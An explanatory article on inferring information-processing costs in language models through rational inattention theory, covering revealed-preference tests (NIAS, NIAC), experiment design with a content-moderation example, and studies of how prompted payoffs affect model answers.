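# Inferring information-processing costs and limited attention in language models

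## What attention and its cost mean for a language model

A language model that receives a text may use part of it and neglect the rest. One line of research treats the model as an economic agent for which information is costly, and tries to infer that cost from the model's answers alone. The underlying theory, rational inattention, comes from macroeconomics. Economists have mostly applied it to human decisions, such as those of shoppers who overlook a sales tax, firms that are slow to change their prices, and volunteers who count balls on a screen. Applying it to language models requires careful wording, because "attention" already names a component of these models and a cost inferred from answers need not be one that the model or anyone else actually incurs.

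### A model that moderates posts

Suppose a platform uses a language model to label posts as hateful or acceptable. An observer can see only the posts, their true labels and the model's answers, not the network's internals or how much it computed. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, studied a similar task with six levels of hatefulness, but two are enough to show the ideas.

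The state is the fact the model has to judge, here whether a post is hateful or acceptable. The action is the model's answer. The signal is whatever the model has extracted from the post about the state, and the observer never sees it. The prior is the probability of each state before the signal, for instance the share of hateful posts in the stream, and the posterior is the probability after it. Utility is a number for how good each action is in each state. An environment is one experimental condition, with its own payoffs, prior or level of noise. For example, the environment changes if the platform tells the model that the penalty for missing a hateful post has risen from one point to nine.

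Bayes' rule leads from prior to posterior:

$$P(\text{hateful}\mid s)=\frac{P(s\mid \text{hateful})\,P(\text{hateful})}{P(s\mid \text{hateful})\,P(\text{hateful})+P(s\mid \text{acceptable})\,P(\text{acceptable})}$$

Suppose half of all posts are hateful, and a signal *s* appears in 90% of the hateful posts and 10% of the acceptable ones. The posterior probability that a post with this signal is hateful is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If only one post in ten is hateful, the same signal gives a posterior of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5.

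A Bayesian utility maximiser updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the action's average utility over the states, weighted by the posterior. Suppose the agent loses four points for missing a hateful post, one point for wrongly flagging an acceptable one and nothing for a correct answer. If the posterior probability that a post is hateful is 0.3, flagging it loses 0.7 points on average and passing it loses 1.2, so the agent flags the post even though it is probably acceptable. With these payoffs, it flags any post with a posterior above 0.2. An observer who sees only the flag cannot tell whether the signal was strong or the threshold was low.

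### How much an answer carries

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Shannon's entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, measures that uncertainty in bits. The mutual information between state and action is the entropy of the state minus the average entropy that remains once the action is known. *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), uses the term in this sense.

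Take 1,000 posts, 500 of each kind, and a model that labels 450 of each kind correctly. Engineers call this pattern, with the same error rate whichever the input, a binary symmetric channel; MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, introduces it with a disk drive that sometimes flips a bit. Before the answer, the uncertainty about a post is exactly 1 bit. After either answer the odds are 90 to 10, and the remaining uncertainty is

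$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47 \text{ bits.}$$

So the answer carries 0.53 bits about the state. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the figure is 0.37 nats.

Information is not proportional to accuracy. In the balanced stream, 75% accuracy carries only 0.19 bits and 99% carries 0.92. A model that gets 90% of posts wrong carries 0.53 bits, the same as one that gets 90% right, because anyone could reverse its labels. Distinguishing the two models requires a utility function. Information also depends on the prior. Where one post in ten is hateful, 90% accuracy on both kinds of post yields just 0.21 bits, because there was less uncertainty to remove.

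### Rational inattention

The economist Christopher Sims formalised the theory. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) assumes that a person's actions can depend on observations only through a channel of finite capacity, where capacity is the most mutual information the channel can pass. In a model, this constraint can play much the same role as the adjustment costs that economists assume to explain sluggish behaviour. *Rational inattention* (Sims, 2005) also appeals to everyday experience. Most people come across far more relevant information than they ever respond to, even though it is free, because their capacity to process it is scarce.

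This inattention is "rational" because the agent chooses what to stay ignorant of. In the standard model, as described by Maćkowiak and colleagues, the agent first chooses how likely each signal is in each state, then receives a signal, forms a posterior and acts. It can choose any pattern of signals, but more informative ones cost more. A moderator of this kind might learn to catch nearly all open slurs and let most sarcasm through, if the payoffs favoured that mix of errors.

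The scarcity can take two forms. Sims's 2003 model sets a fixed limit on mutual information. In later models, the agent instead maximises expected utility minus a cost of λ units of utility per nat, where λ is the unit information cost. Higher rewards lead an agent with this cost to acquire more information, whereas an agent with a fixed limit can only redirect its attention. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about fixed limits and reanalyses experiments on people. In one experiment, subjects had to say whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls on a screen were red. When the reward for a right answer rose from a 5% to a 95% chance of a cash prize, the share of right answers rose from 67% to 75%, which suggests a cost rather than a fixed limit. In a task of judging angles, though, the reanalysis found no strong evidence against a fixed limit,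 so even for people the answer depends on the task.

Sims also warned against lumping together different costs: processing information already at hand, the "wiring" that brings it in, such as a subscription or a telephone line, and investigating what nobody yet knows, as in a clinical trial. In the moderation example, the post is already in the prompt, so neglecting it would reflect a processing cost. The provider's fee for each token (the word fragments in which models read and write) is closer to wiring, and searching the author's earlier posts is investigation. An experiment that lets several of these costs vary at once will produce a single inferred cost that doesn't measure any one of them.

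### Inferring aims and costs from choices

Economists cannot observe preferences or signals directly. To infer preferences, they use revealed preference, a method that goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938 and Sydney Afriat in 1967. They look at what a person chose and the options that person had, and ask whether any utility function would make those choices the best available. If one does, the choices also narrow down which utility functions are possible.

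Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, extended this reasoning to information costs. They use state-dependent choice data, which record how often each action is chosen in each state, separately for each environment. They then compute a "revealed posterior" for every action. In the moderation example, 500 posts were labeled "hateful" and 450 of them were hateful, so the revealed posterior that a post with this label is hateful is 0.9. Two conditions on these data, NIAS and NIAC, determine whether some cost of information could explain all the choices together.

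Revealed posteriors can understate the information in a model's signals. Suppose the model forms two kinds of signal that both lead to the label "hateful", one with a posterior of 0.99 and one with 0.81, equally often, and does the mirror image for "acceptable". The observer sees a posterior of 0.9 for each label and computes 0.53 bits, but the signals carried 0.61. Caplin and Dean prove that the revealed version is never more informative than the true one. Within the theory the two match, because information is costly and an agent would not acquire a distinction that makes no difference to its action. There is no obvious reason to expect the same of a language model. Its internal state after reading a post may register the topic, the tone and the likely target, and a one-word label discards nearly all of that. The 0.53 bits are therefore a lower bound on what the model extracted. *Rationalizable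 learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) shows that stronger assumptions about how an agent learns allow sharper conclusions about what it learned.

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes tests of this family as yielding bounds on relative costs and as suited to settings where the researcher knows both the prior beliefs and the payoffs. For a language model, both are uncertain. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had several models make diagnoses in four medical domains. Since the same choice can fit different utilities under different beliefs, as with the flagged post at a posterior of 0.3, they asked each model separately for its probability that the patient had the condition. They also put explicit costs for each type of error into the prompt, and the models struggled to adopt them. An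 experimenter who writes "a missed hateful post costs nine points" in a prompt therefore can't assume that the model will act on that penalty.

### Three things called attention

Jain and Krishnamurthy justify using rational inattention theory partly by its similarity to self-attention in name and purpose. They call self-attention "a special type of rational inattention mechanism" because both prioritize some information over the rest. The similarity is real but loose, and the comparison conflates three quantities.

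Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer, the network design behind most language models. They set how strongly each position in the text draws on each earlier one. The information that reaches the answer is a separate quantity. It is 0.53 bits in the example, and it depends only on how answers line up with states. Computation is the arithmetic the hardware performs, and it grows with the length of the post and with any reasoning tokens, the text a model generates to work on a problem before it answers.

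A large attention weight need not mean that the model uses much information from that position. The model may put a large weight on a slur and still give the answer it would have given without it, because later layers don't use the information from that position. A small weight on a word also need not mean that the model lacks its information. By the middle layers, the representation of a full stop at the end of a post may summarise the whole sentence, so a model that attends only to the full stop can still use the earlier words. The total weight also can't show how much attention a post receives, because in the usual design each position's weights sum to one, whether the post is full of clues or gibberish.

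The amount of computation a model does depends neither on its attention weights nor on how informative its answers are. A standard transformer computes a weight for every permitted pair of positions, and a weight near zero takes as much arithmetic as a large one. Two posts of equal length take the same computation to read, even if one is in a language the model barely knows and its answer is close to a guess. A model can also write several hundred reasoning tokens and end on the label it would have given immediately. Changing "one point" to "nine points" in the prompt barely changes the prompt's length but may change which posts the model flags.

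This doesn't undermine the tests, which use only states and answers. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) ran tests of the same family on a convolutional network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, which had no attention weights. But a result from such a test is not a finding about attention weights or the computing bill.

### Paying a cost and behaving as if

In the X-ray study, Caplin and colleagues say they model the network "as if" and not "as is", because engineers understand the parts of a modern network but nobody can solve the whole analytically. Economists likewise model people's choices without a full account of eye movements or firing neurons. Caplin and colleagues call the resulting costs pseudo-costs because they may have no relation to any resource the algorithm uses.

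A language model could show a pseudo-cost even if processing information costs it nothing. People tend to take more care when the stakes are high, so a model trained on their writing might answer more carefully when a prompt mentions high stakes, while doing the same amount of arithmetic per token. Random choice could also produce a pseudo-cost. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that when all actions look equally good beforehand, an agent with a mutual-information cost chooses with exactly the probabilities of the logit model, a standard formula for noisy choice. Language models normally pick each token at random using a formula of the same shape, and Yamin and colleagues fit a logit model with no information cost to language models' diagnoses. In the balanced moderation task, 90% accuracy therefore fits an agent that limited its reading and then acted without error as well as it fits one that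 knew every label but chose wrongly one time in ten. The two accounts make different predictions when the prior, the set of available answers or the relative penalties for the two errors change, because an agent with an information cost then also shifts its general leaning towards one answer or another, which the plain logit formula leaves out.

Conversely, a model that writes 2,000 reasoning tokens about every post, whatever the stakes, is expensive to run but makes no trade-off that a researcher could infer from its answers.

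The two kinds of knowledge have different uses for an observer. If a pseudo-cost holds steady across environments, the platform could use it to forecast how the model's errors will shift when the platform raises the penalty for missed posts or when a wave of abuse changes the prior. The working-paper version of *Modeling Machine Learning* proposes using such costs to choose better loss functions, the scores that training minimises. Yamin and colleagues found that revealed preferences helped to predict how much an intervention would improve a model's decisions, even where the model was not fully consistent. Knowing a resource cost helps the platform decide what to buy. If the model misses sarcastic abuse because it stops reasoning too soon, a larger allowance of reasoning tokens may fix the problem at a price the platform can work out in advance. If the model misses the abuse for another reason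 and only behaves as if reading were costly, the platform could pay for the extra tokens without any change in the labels.

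## Designing the experiment and collecting the choices

Every test of costly attention starts from state-dependent choice data, a table of answers by state for each environment. Dean and Neligh (2018) collected such tables from people in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, using the ball-counting task described earlier, and most of their procedure carries over to a language model. The volunteers knew in advance how likely each number of red balls was and had no time limit. Each person faced two to four decision problems and repeated each one 50 to 75 times. Anyone could have counted the balls, so Dean and Neligh attributed the errors to an unwillingness to spend time and effort on better information.

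### Setting up the task

The researcher first needs states with reliable true labels. The number of balls can be checked by counting, but whether a post is hateful is a judgement, and a wrong label looks like inattention by the model. If 5% of the labels in a balanced set are wrong, a model that reads every post perfectly scores 95%, and its answers appear to carry 0.71 bits each instead of 1. One remedy is to write the texts for the experiment. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short descriptions of invented people so that the right label followed from the text or, where the text gave no evidence, was "cannot determine".

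The text should also contain enough information to determine the state. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four models to judge from eight facts about a patient whether she would develop diabetes. Standard classifiers score about 0.83 on these data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. A model that used everything in the prompt would therefore still make many errors, and a researcher who ignored this limit would wrongly attribute them to limited attention.

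A model may also draw an answer from its training rather than from the text. When Wang and Song put the names of 995 public figures into texts that gave no clue to anyone's occupation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered with the famous person's occupation in 17% of cases. Posts from a well-known public dataset carry a similar risk, since the model may have been trained on them and their labels.

Fixing the prior is difficult when each post goes into a separate call, because the share of hateful posts in the test set can't influence the model. Its prior can come only from a sentence in the prompt and from training. Dean and Neligh told their subjects the prior, and acknowledged that their tests therefore also assumed the subjects had internalized it. Separate calls do, however, let the researcher state that one post in ten is hateful, test equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful posts, and reweight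 the results afterwards.

The actions should be a few fixed labels, because free text needs a grader, and the grader's mistakes end up in the data. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, audited 240 free-text replies. A language-model grader matched the hand-checked labels on 97.1% of them, and a rule-based grader matched on 83.8%. The list of permitted answers also affects behaviour. Moon gave trivia questions to 12 versions of small open models, with a scoring rule that rewarded abstaining when unsure. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% under the same rule. The list and its wording must therefore stay the same in every environment. Refusals and unreadable replies need a separate column in the data.

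The researcher then defines the environments, runs the same posts through each, and counts the model's choices. Suppose a model judges 500 hateful and 500 acceptable posts in each of two environments. It loses one point for flagging an acceptable post in either environment, but missing a hateful post loses it one point in the first and nine in the second.

| Environment | True label | Flagged | Passed |
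|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 1 point | Hateful | 400 | 100 |
| A miss costs 1 point | Acceptable | 100 | 400 |
| A miss costs 9 points | Hateful | 460 | 40 |
| A miss costs 9 points | Acceptable | 200 | 300 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the state-dependent choice data. The model catches 80% of hateful posts in the first environment and 92% in the second, but its wrong flags rise from 20% to 40%, and the mutual information between label and answer falls from 0.28 to 0.24 bits. The model flags more readily in the second environment without distinguishing hateful posts from others any better, so a researcher who recorded only the hit rate would wrongly conclude that it was paying closer attention. Flagging more readily is still a sensible response, because when each miss loses nine points, it cuts the average loss per post from 1 point to 0.56.

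### What to vary

Noise is the easiest thing to vary, for instance by deleting words from the posts or adding typing errors. This shows how fast the answers deteriorate as the text gets worse, but not that the model chooses how much to learn, because any reader does worse on a garbled post. NIAC can't show that either if only the noise varies. It tests whether exchanging what the model learned between environments would raise total utility, and when every environment has the same payoffs and prior, an exchange only reorders the terms of the sum. NIAC also assumes one cost function throughout, whereas noise changes how hard it is to learn a given amount.

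Varying the prior shows how well the model uses what it has learned. Dean and Neligh raised the probability of one state in steps from 0.5 to 0.85 and kept the payoffs constant. An agent that ignores base rates would pick the wrong action more often as this probability rises, but they found little sign of this in people. NIAC again imposes no restriction, because the general theory allows the cost of information to depend on the prior. But the version with a mutual-information cost predicts that the posteriors behind each action should stay the same after a small change in the prior. The evidence for this in people was mixed.

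Testing whether attention responds to incentives requires changing the payoffs. When Dean and Neligh raised the reward in the ball experiment, they kept it the same for a right answer in either state. They paid in chances of a prize because expected utility is proportional to probability but not necessarily to money. When both rewards rise together, the best threshold stays at a posterior of 0.5, so any gain in accuracy has to come from better information. The nine-point penalty in the moderation example instead lowers the best threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, so the answers should change even if the model gets no more information. A good study uses unequal penalties to check whether payoffs affect the model's answers at all, and equal increases in both rewards to test whether incentives affect its attention.

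Dean and Neligh also varied the set of actions. People first chose between a safe option and one that paid slightly more in one state and less in the other, so they had little reason to find out the state. Adding a third option, which paid a large prize in one state and nothing in the other, gave them a reason to find out, and once they had, they chose the second option more often than before. An agent with a fixed signal would never do this. The test is hard to interpret with a language model, because Moon's models changed their behaviour dramatically when a single line named an option.

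### A payoff in a prompt may not be an incentive

The volunteers in the ball experiment could win real money, while a language model receives nothing. Telling the model about penalties may have no effect, or it may change the answers because the model has learned to follow scoring rules or to imitate the care people take.

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested the effect of offering models money. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small Sudokus. A control prompt mentioned neither money nor human participants. Four other prompts formed a 2×2 design. Each either offered 50 cents per correct answer or said there was no payment, and either did or did not tell the model that it was a human participant. Every model attempted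 every task 20 times under each prompt.

Average accuracy was 68.5% in the control. Without the human persona, accuracy was 68.1% when the prompt ruled out payment and 68.6% when it offered money. With the persona, accuracy was 68.6% in both cases.

For any single model and task, this null result rules out little, because each prompt gives only 20 answers. At 68% accuracy, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for one prompt and about 15 for the difference between two. Such a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the money changes accuracy by about 40 points. Most of the observed differences were within 10 points, or two answers out of 20.

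Pooling all models and tasks gives 3,680 answers per prompt. In their appendix, Belotti and colleagues fit a logit model with a separate constant for each model and task. The estimated effect of the offer, without the persona, is 0.045 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.070. (Some of the p-values printed with these estimates exceed 1, which is impossible, so the estimates and standard errors are a better guide.) Going by the raw averages, 0.045 corresponds to about half a point of accuracy, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to +2 points. This interval excludes an average effect close to the eight-point improvement people showed in the ball experiment. However, for a single model across all eight tasks, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is about 10 points, and the average could hide a few responsive models.

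The tasks and settings also left little room for improvement. Average accuracy in the control condition was at least 90% on four of the eight tasks. Belotti and colleagues set reasoning effort to "high" on models that allowed it, capped output at 2,048 tokens and marked longer replies wrong. A model that reasoned longer for the bonus could therefore have lost accuracy by exceeding the cap. They explain the result by saying that models can't adjust their effort because each query triggers a fixed computation. That explanation doesn't fit reasoning models well, since they write more tokens for some problems than for others. The study compared the prompts only on accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the offer changed how much the models reasoned.

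### Prompts that did change behaviour

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 found that a sentence about stakes in the prompt can change a model's answers. Wang and Song added one to the prompts for their texts without evidence. A warning that the project removes annotators with low accuracy raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of unsupported occupation labels from 17.0% to 25.7%, and a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine" raised it to 29.3%. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed. Because these texts contained nothing more to find, GPT-5.6 Luna's increases can't have come from closer reading, only from answering from memory more often.

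There is also some evidence that prompts affect effort. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that threatening five older models, including GPT-4o, with losing money consistently lengthened their answers. Promising 1,000 dollars had mixed effects, and calling the task meaningless made the work worse. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compared praise for caution with praise for confidence in prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Praise for caution lengthened the hidden reasoning by almost 550 characters. At the high reasoning setting, accuracy was also higher with praise for caution, at 79% against 67%. With 24 runs per condition, that is 19 correct answers against 16, a difference of about one standard error.

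Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, compared the effects of rewards and instructions. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices. Then they asked for essays, translations and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome if the text won a competition. Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of the pairs they could decide, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompts differed instead in whether they simply urged the model to do well, the judges preferred the text from the urging prompt in 76.8%, which shows that the models could write better when asked and that the judges could recognise the improvement.

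Telling a model to "do your best" is a poor substitute for a payoff in a study of information costs. Applying the theory requires knowing how much more a right answer is worth in one environment than in another, and the instruction doesn't specify an amount. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports a related result, that verbal incentives restating a goal the agent already had changed little, while penalties in the task's reward structure had more effect.

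Several studies varied the size of the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). At a penalty of 100, that threshold is 99%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and their models almost never abstained, even on very hard questions. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence in the decision made almost no difference. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same insensitivity to the penalty in 11 models.

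The finding is not universal. Kalai and colleagues had proposed stating a confidence threshold in the prompt. Moon recounts that when they tried this on four frontier models, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still scored worse at high thresholds than they would have by never answering. The small models Moon tested ignored the threshold even when they had nothing left to estimate, because Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Many of the models in these studies are small or about a year old, so researchers need to repeat the check on the model they are studying.

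### Alternatives to offering money

Unequal error costs make the best replacement for a cash offer in a prompt, because the correct response is known. With cost *c*<sub>FP</sub> for a false alarm and *c*<sub>FN</sub> for a miss, the model should act whenever its probability exceeds

$$p^{*}=\frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}}+c_{\text{FN}}}.$$

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) used five pairs of costs, with thresholds from 0.09 to 0.91, and expressed each pair in eight ways, including as an insurance problem and as a bet. They asked for the model's probability before showing it any payoffs, then posed the decision in a fresh context. Small models often acted against the probability they had just stated. They also changed that probability once they saw payoffs, even though the evidence was the same. Stating a cost can distort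 a model's beliefs as well as its actions, and researchers can detect this only by asking about beliefs separately.

The experiment should also vary the penalty for each type of error. A higher penalty for missed cases should push a model towards "high risk", and a higher penalty for false alarms should push it towards "low risk". A model that merely reacts to large numbers will move the same way both times. Liu and colleagues tested 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, in three phrasings on four models. Answers moved in opposite directions and followed the order of the ratios in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. The comparison condition needs a cost sentence too, because even one that penalised both errors equally shifted the models' answers. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a related problem. Its scoring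 paragraph deducted nine points for a wrong answer and none for "cannot solve", but it also reminded models that they could decline, so its effect cannot be attributed to the payoff alone.

Token budgets avoid the problem of whether the model believes in the reward, because they limit reasoning by force. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that the best limit differed between models and between tests, at 1,000 tokens in some cases and 2,000 in others. But models don't always use the number of tokens requested. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) set ceilings of up to 8,192 thinking tokens, and actual use departed from the ceiling in ways that varied by provider. According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), capping the reasoning changes only its length, whereas the effort levels of OpenAI's gpt-oss models also alter the system prompt. A budget shows what a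 given amount of reasoning achieves, but because the researcher picks the amount, it can't show how much the model would have reasoned at different stakes.

Giving the model a budget for queries restores that choice. It might start with ten points and spend one on each earlier post by the same author that it wants to see. The experimenter can then see which posts it requests, although the points are again only words in a prompt. The same change may also have different effects on how a model gathers evidence and how it uses it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), gpt-oss-20b sampled evidence over several rounds before drawing a conclusion. More reasoning effort cut its losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points but its losses from poor sampling by only 3.0.

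A penalty is certain to affect the model only when it is applied in training, because training changes the weights. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty for wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 increased abstention on competition mathematics from almost nothing to 34%. The earlier X-ray study also varied payoffs through the training loss. But each payoff produces a different network, so these experiments compare several models rather than one model in several environments.

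### Calls, temperature and wording

Each post should go into its own call, with nothing carried over from earlier calls, as in Wang and Song's study. If 50 posts share a prompt, the answer to the tenth may depend on the nine before it, so the 50 answers can't be treated as independent observations. Repeating one post 50 times is no substitute for using 50 different posts. Dean and Neligh rearranged the balls on every trial so that nobody could memorise a pattern, and they assumed that all arrangements were equally hard. But posts differ in difficulty (an open slur is easier to spot than sarcasm), which is another reason to use the same posts in every environment.

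Temperature sets how randomly a model picks each token. At zero it always takes the most likely one, and nearly all the variation in the table comes from differences between posts. Higher settings add the kind of chance errors that can pass for a cost of information. The setting therefore has to stay constant, but commercial providers may hide it. Yamin and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the noise. They compared one probability stated at the time of the decision with the average of five stated earlier. If single statements vary with a standard deviation of σ<sub>C</sub> at the decision and σ<sub>A</sub> before it, a model whose belief has not moved will still show an average gap of

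$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_A^2/5}.$$

When both deviations are 5 percentage points, only a gap larger than 4.4 points is evidence of a real shift. Liu and colleagues avoided sampling by reading the probabilities of "high" and "low" from the network's output. This requires access to those probabilities, and it doesn't work in one step for a model that reasons before answering, because the answer depends on which reasoning the model happened to write.

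Wording can matter more than the payoffs. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) got very different results from the same model after small changes to the prompt or the scoring. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much money would make up for an inconvenience such as lost time, and translating the prompt from English raised some of the amounts by up to two orders of magnitude. A researcher should therefore test every payoff with several wordings and report the results for each wording.

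Researchers can also easily keep trying wordings until one produces an effect. Wang and Song guarded against this by exploring with 300 of their public figures, fixing their hypotheses, and then testing those hypotheses once on the other 695. The effects of the bonus and the threat held up in the test. A famous name had also improved GPT-5.6 Luna's rating of a job applicant by 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, but this effect shrank to 0.15 points in the test and was no longer statistically significant.

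### How many posts

For a share *p* measured on *n* independent posts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 200 posts and 88% accuracy it is 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 83.5% to 92.5%. Comparing two environments takes far more posts than that might suggest. To have an 80% chance of telling 80% accuracy from 85%, at the usual 5% significance level and with different posts in each condition, a study needs

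$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times 0.20+0.85\times 0.15)}{(0.85-0.80)^2}\approx 900$$

posts per condition. Using the same posts in both conditions helps, because their difficulty then cancels out. If the higher payoff turns 7.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 2.5% from right to wrong, about 300 posts are enough.

Repeated calls on the same posts improve precision less than new posts do. Suppose the model judges each of the 200 posts five times. If it always gives the same answer to the same post, the standard error stays at 2.3 points. It would fall to 1.0 only if repeated answers to one post varied as much as answers to different posts. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would overstate the precision. The usual remedy is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole posts, each with all its answers.

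State-dependent data need enough posts in each state. If one in ten posts in a stream is hateful, a sample of 900 contains only about 90 hateful posts, and a hit rate of 80% has a standard error of 4.2 points. Using 450 posts of each kind reduces the standard error to 1.9 points, and the results can be reweighted afterwards to match the stream. Showing the model all 900 posts at four payoff levels in three wordings would take 10,800 calls. The most expensive model that Belotti and colleagues tested cost less than two cents per call on their short tasks, so a study of this size would cost little more than 200 dollars.

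## Testing whether the choices fit costly attention

Choices can contradict the theory of costly attention in two ways. The model may act badly on what it has learned, or it may learn more where learning is worth less. NIAS rules out the bad use of information and NIAC rules out the misplaced attention. A stricter condition, NIS, holds only for agents whose attention is limited but free. All three need a utility for every action in every state, and here the researcher takes the payoffs in the prompt at face value. (If the utilities are unknown, the researcher can search for some that satisfy the same inequalities.)

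### Acting on what the model learned

Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, characterised the choices of a Bayesian utility maximiser whose information the observer cannot see. Choices fit such an agent exactly when no wholesale switch from one action to another would raise utility. Let $P_i(a,\omega)$ be the share of posts in environment $i$ that have true label $\omega$ and receive answer $a$, and let $u_i(a,\omega)$ be the utility of that answer. NIAS requires, for every answer $a$ and every alternative $b$,

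$$\sum_{\omega}P_i(a,\omega)\,u_i(a,\omega)\;\ge\;\sum_{\omega}P_i(a,\omega)\,u_i(b,\omega).$$

For a moderator with two labels, this means that it would not help to flag all the posts it passed or to pass all the posts it flagged.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts, half of them hateful, and flags 70% of the hateful ones and 10% of the acceptable ones. It passes 600 posts, of which 150 are hateful, so a passed post is hateful with probability 0.25. If a miss loses five points and a false alarm loses one, passing such a post loses 1.25 points on average, while flagging it would lose 0.75, so the labels violate NIAS. The model's labels lose 800 points in total, while flagging every post would lose 500. The same labels would satisfy NIAS if a miss lost three points or less.

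With these penalties, an optimal agent passes a post only if its posterior is below 1/6. If every signal that led to a pass met that condition, the average posterior over passed posts would also be below 1/6. The average is 0.25, so hidden signals can't make these choices optimal. Conversely, when the revealed posteriors all lie on the right side of the threshold, an agent who held exactly those beliefs would have given the same answers, so the data fit at least one Bayesian utility maximiser.

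A failure doesn't identify its cause. The model may have ignored the penalty in the prompt, or it may have read the posts perfectly and then answered erratically. A model that identifies every label correctly but reports the wrong one a tenth of the time produces a revealed posterior of 0.1 for passed posts, and it fails NIAS when the penalty for a miss is more than nine times the penalty for a false alarm.

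With equal error costs and balanced states, NIAS is very easy to satisfy. Let $h$ be the share of hateful posts that the model flags and $f$ the share of acceptable ones. Flagged posts are mostly hateful if $h\ge f$, and passed posts are mostly acceptable if $1-f\ge 1-h$, which is the same inequality. It holds whenever average accuracy, $(h+1-f)/2$, is at least 50%, so a model that is right 51% of the time satisfies NIAS. Caplin and Dean ran a balanced ball-counting experiment that paid between 2 and 30 dollars for a right answer. Only one of their 46 subjects violated NIAS significantly, which is reassuring about the subjects but not very surprising given how easy the condition is to satisfy.

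An uneven prior makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose the prompt states that one post in ten is hateful, and the model classifies 80% of each kind correctly. Only 31% of the posts it flags are hateful, so it would do better to pass every post and be right 90% of the time instead of 80%. The researcher should therefore weight the two kinds of post by the prior in the prompt when computing $P_i$, even if the test set contains equal numbers of each.

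### Learning more where it pays more

NIAC requires that a model could not earn more in total by swapping its attention between environments. Suppose a right answer earns one point in the first environment and two in the second, half the posts are hateful, and the model is equally accurate on hateful and non-hateful posts. Its accuracy is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second. On one post from each environment, it earns an average of 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2 points in total. If it had swapped its attention between the environments, it would have earned 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3, so its choices violate NIAC.

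No cost of attention can explain these choices. When each answer was worth one point, the model used the more accurate attention and gained 0.1 points, so the extra cost of that attention can't exceed 0.1 points. When each answer was worth two points, the model declined the same attention, although it would have gained 0.2 points, so the extra cost must be at least 0.2 points.

If the accuracies are instead 0.7 at one point and 0.8 at two, the model earns 2.3 points, and swapping the accuracies would reduce this to 2.2, so NIAC holds. The model did not use the better attention for a gain of 0.1 points but did for a gain of 0.2, so the better attention costs between 0.1 and 0.2 points more per post than the worse.

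The general statement needs a symbol for the value of borrowed information. Let

$$V_{ij}=\sum_{a}\max_{b}\sum_{\omega}P_j(a,\omega)\,u_i(b,\omega)$$

be the most an agent could earn with environment $i$'s payoffs if it knew only what the answers in environment $j$ reveal. NIAC requires that for every closed cycle of environments $i_1,i_2,\dots,i_L$, with $i_{L+1}=i_1$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L}V_{i_k i_k}\;\ge\;\sum_{k=1}^{L}V_{i_k i_{k+1}}.$$

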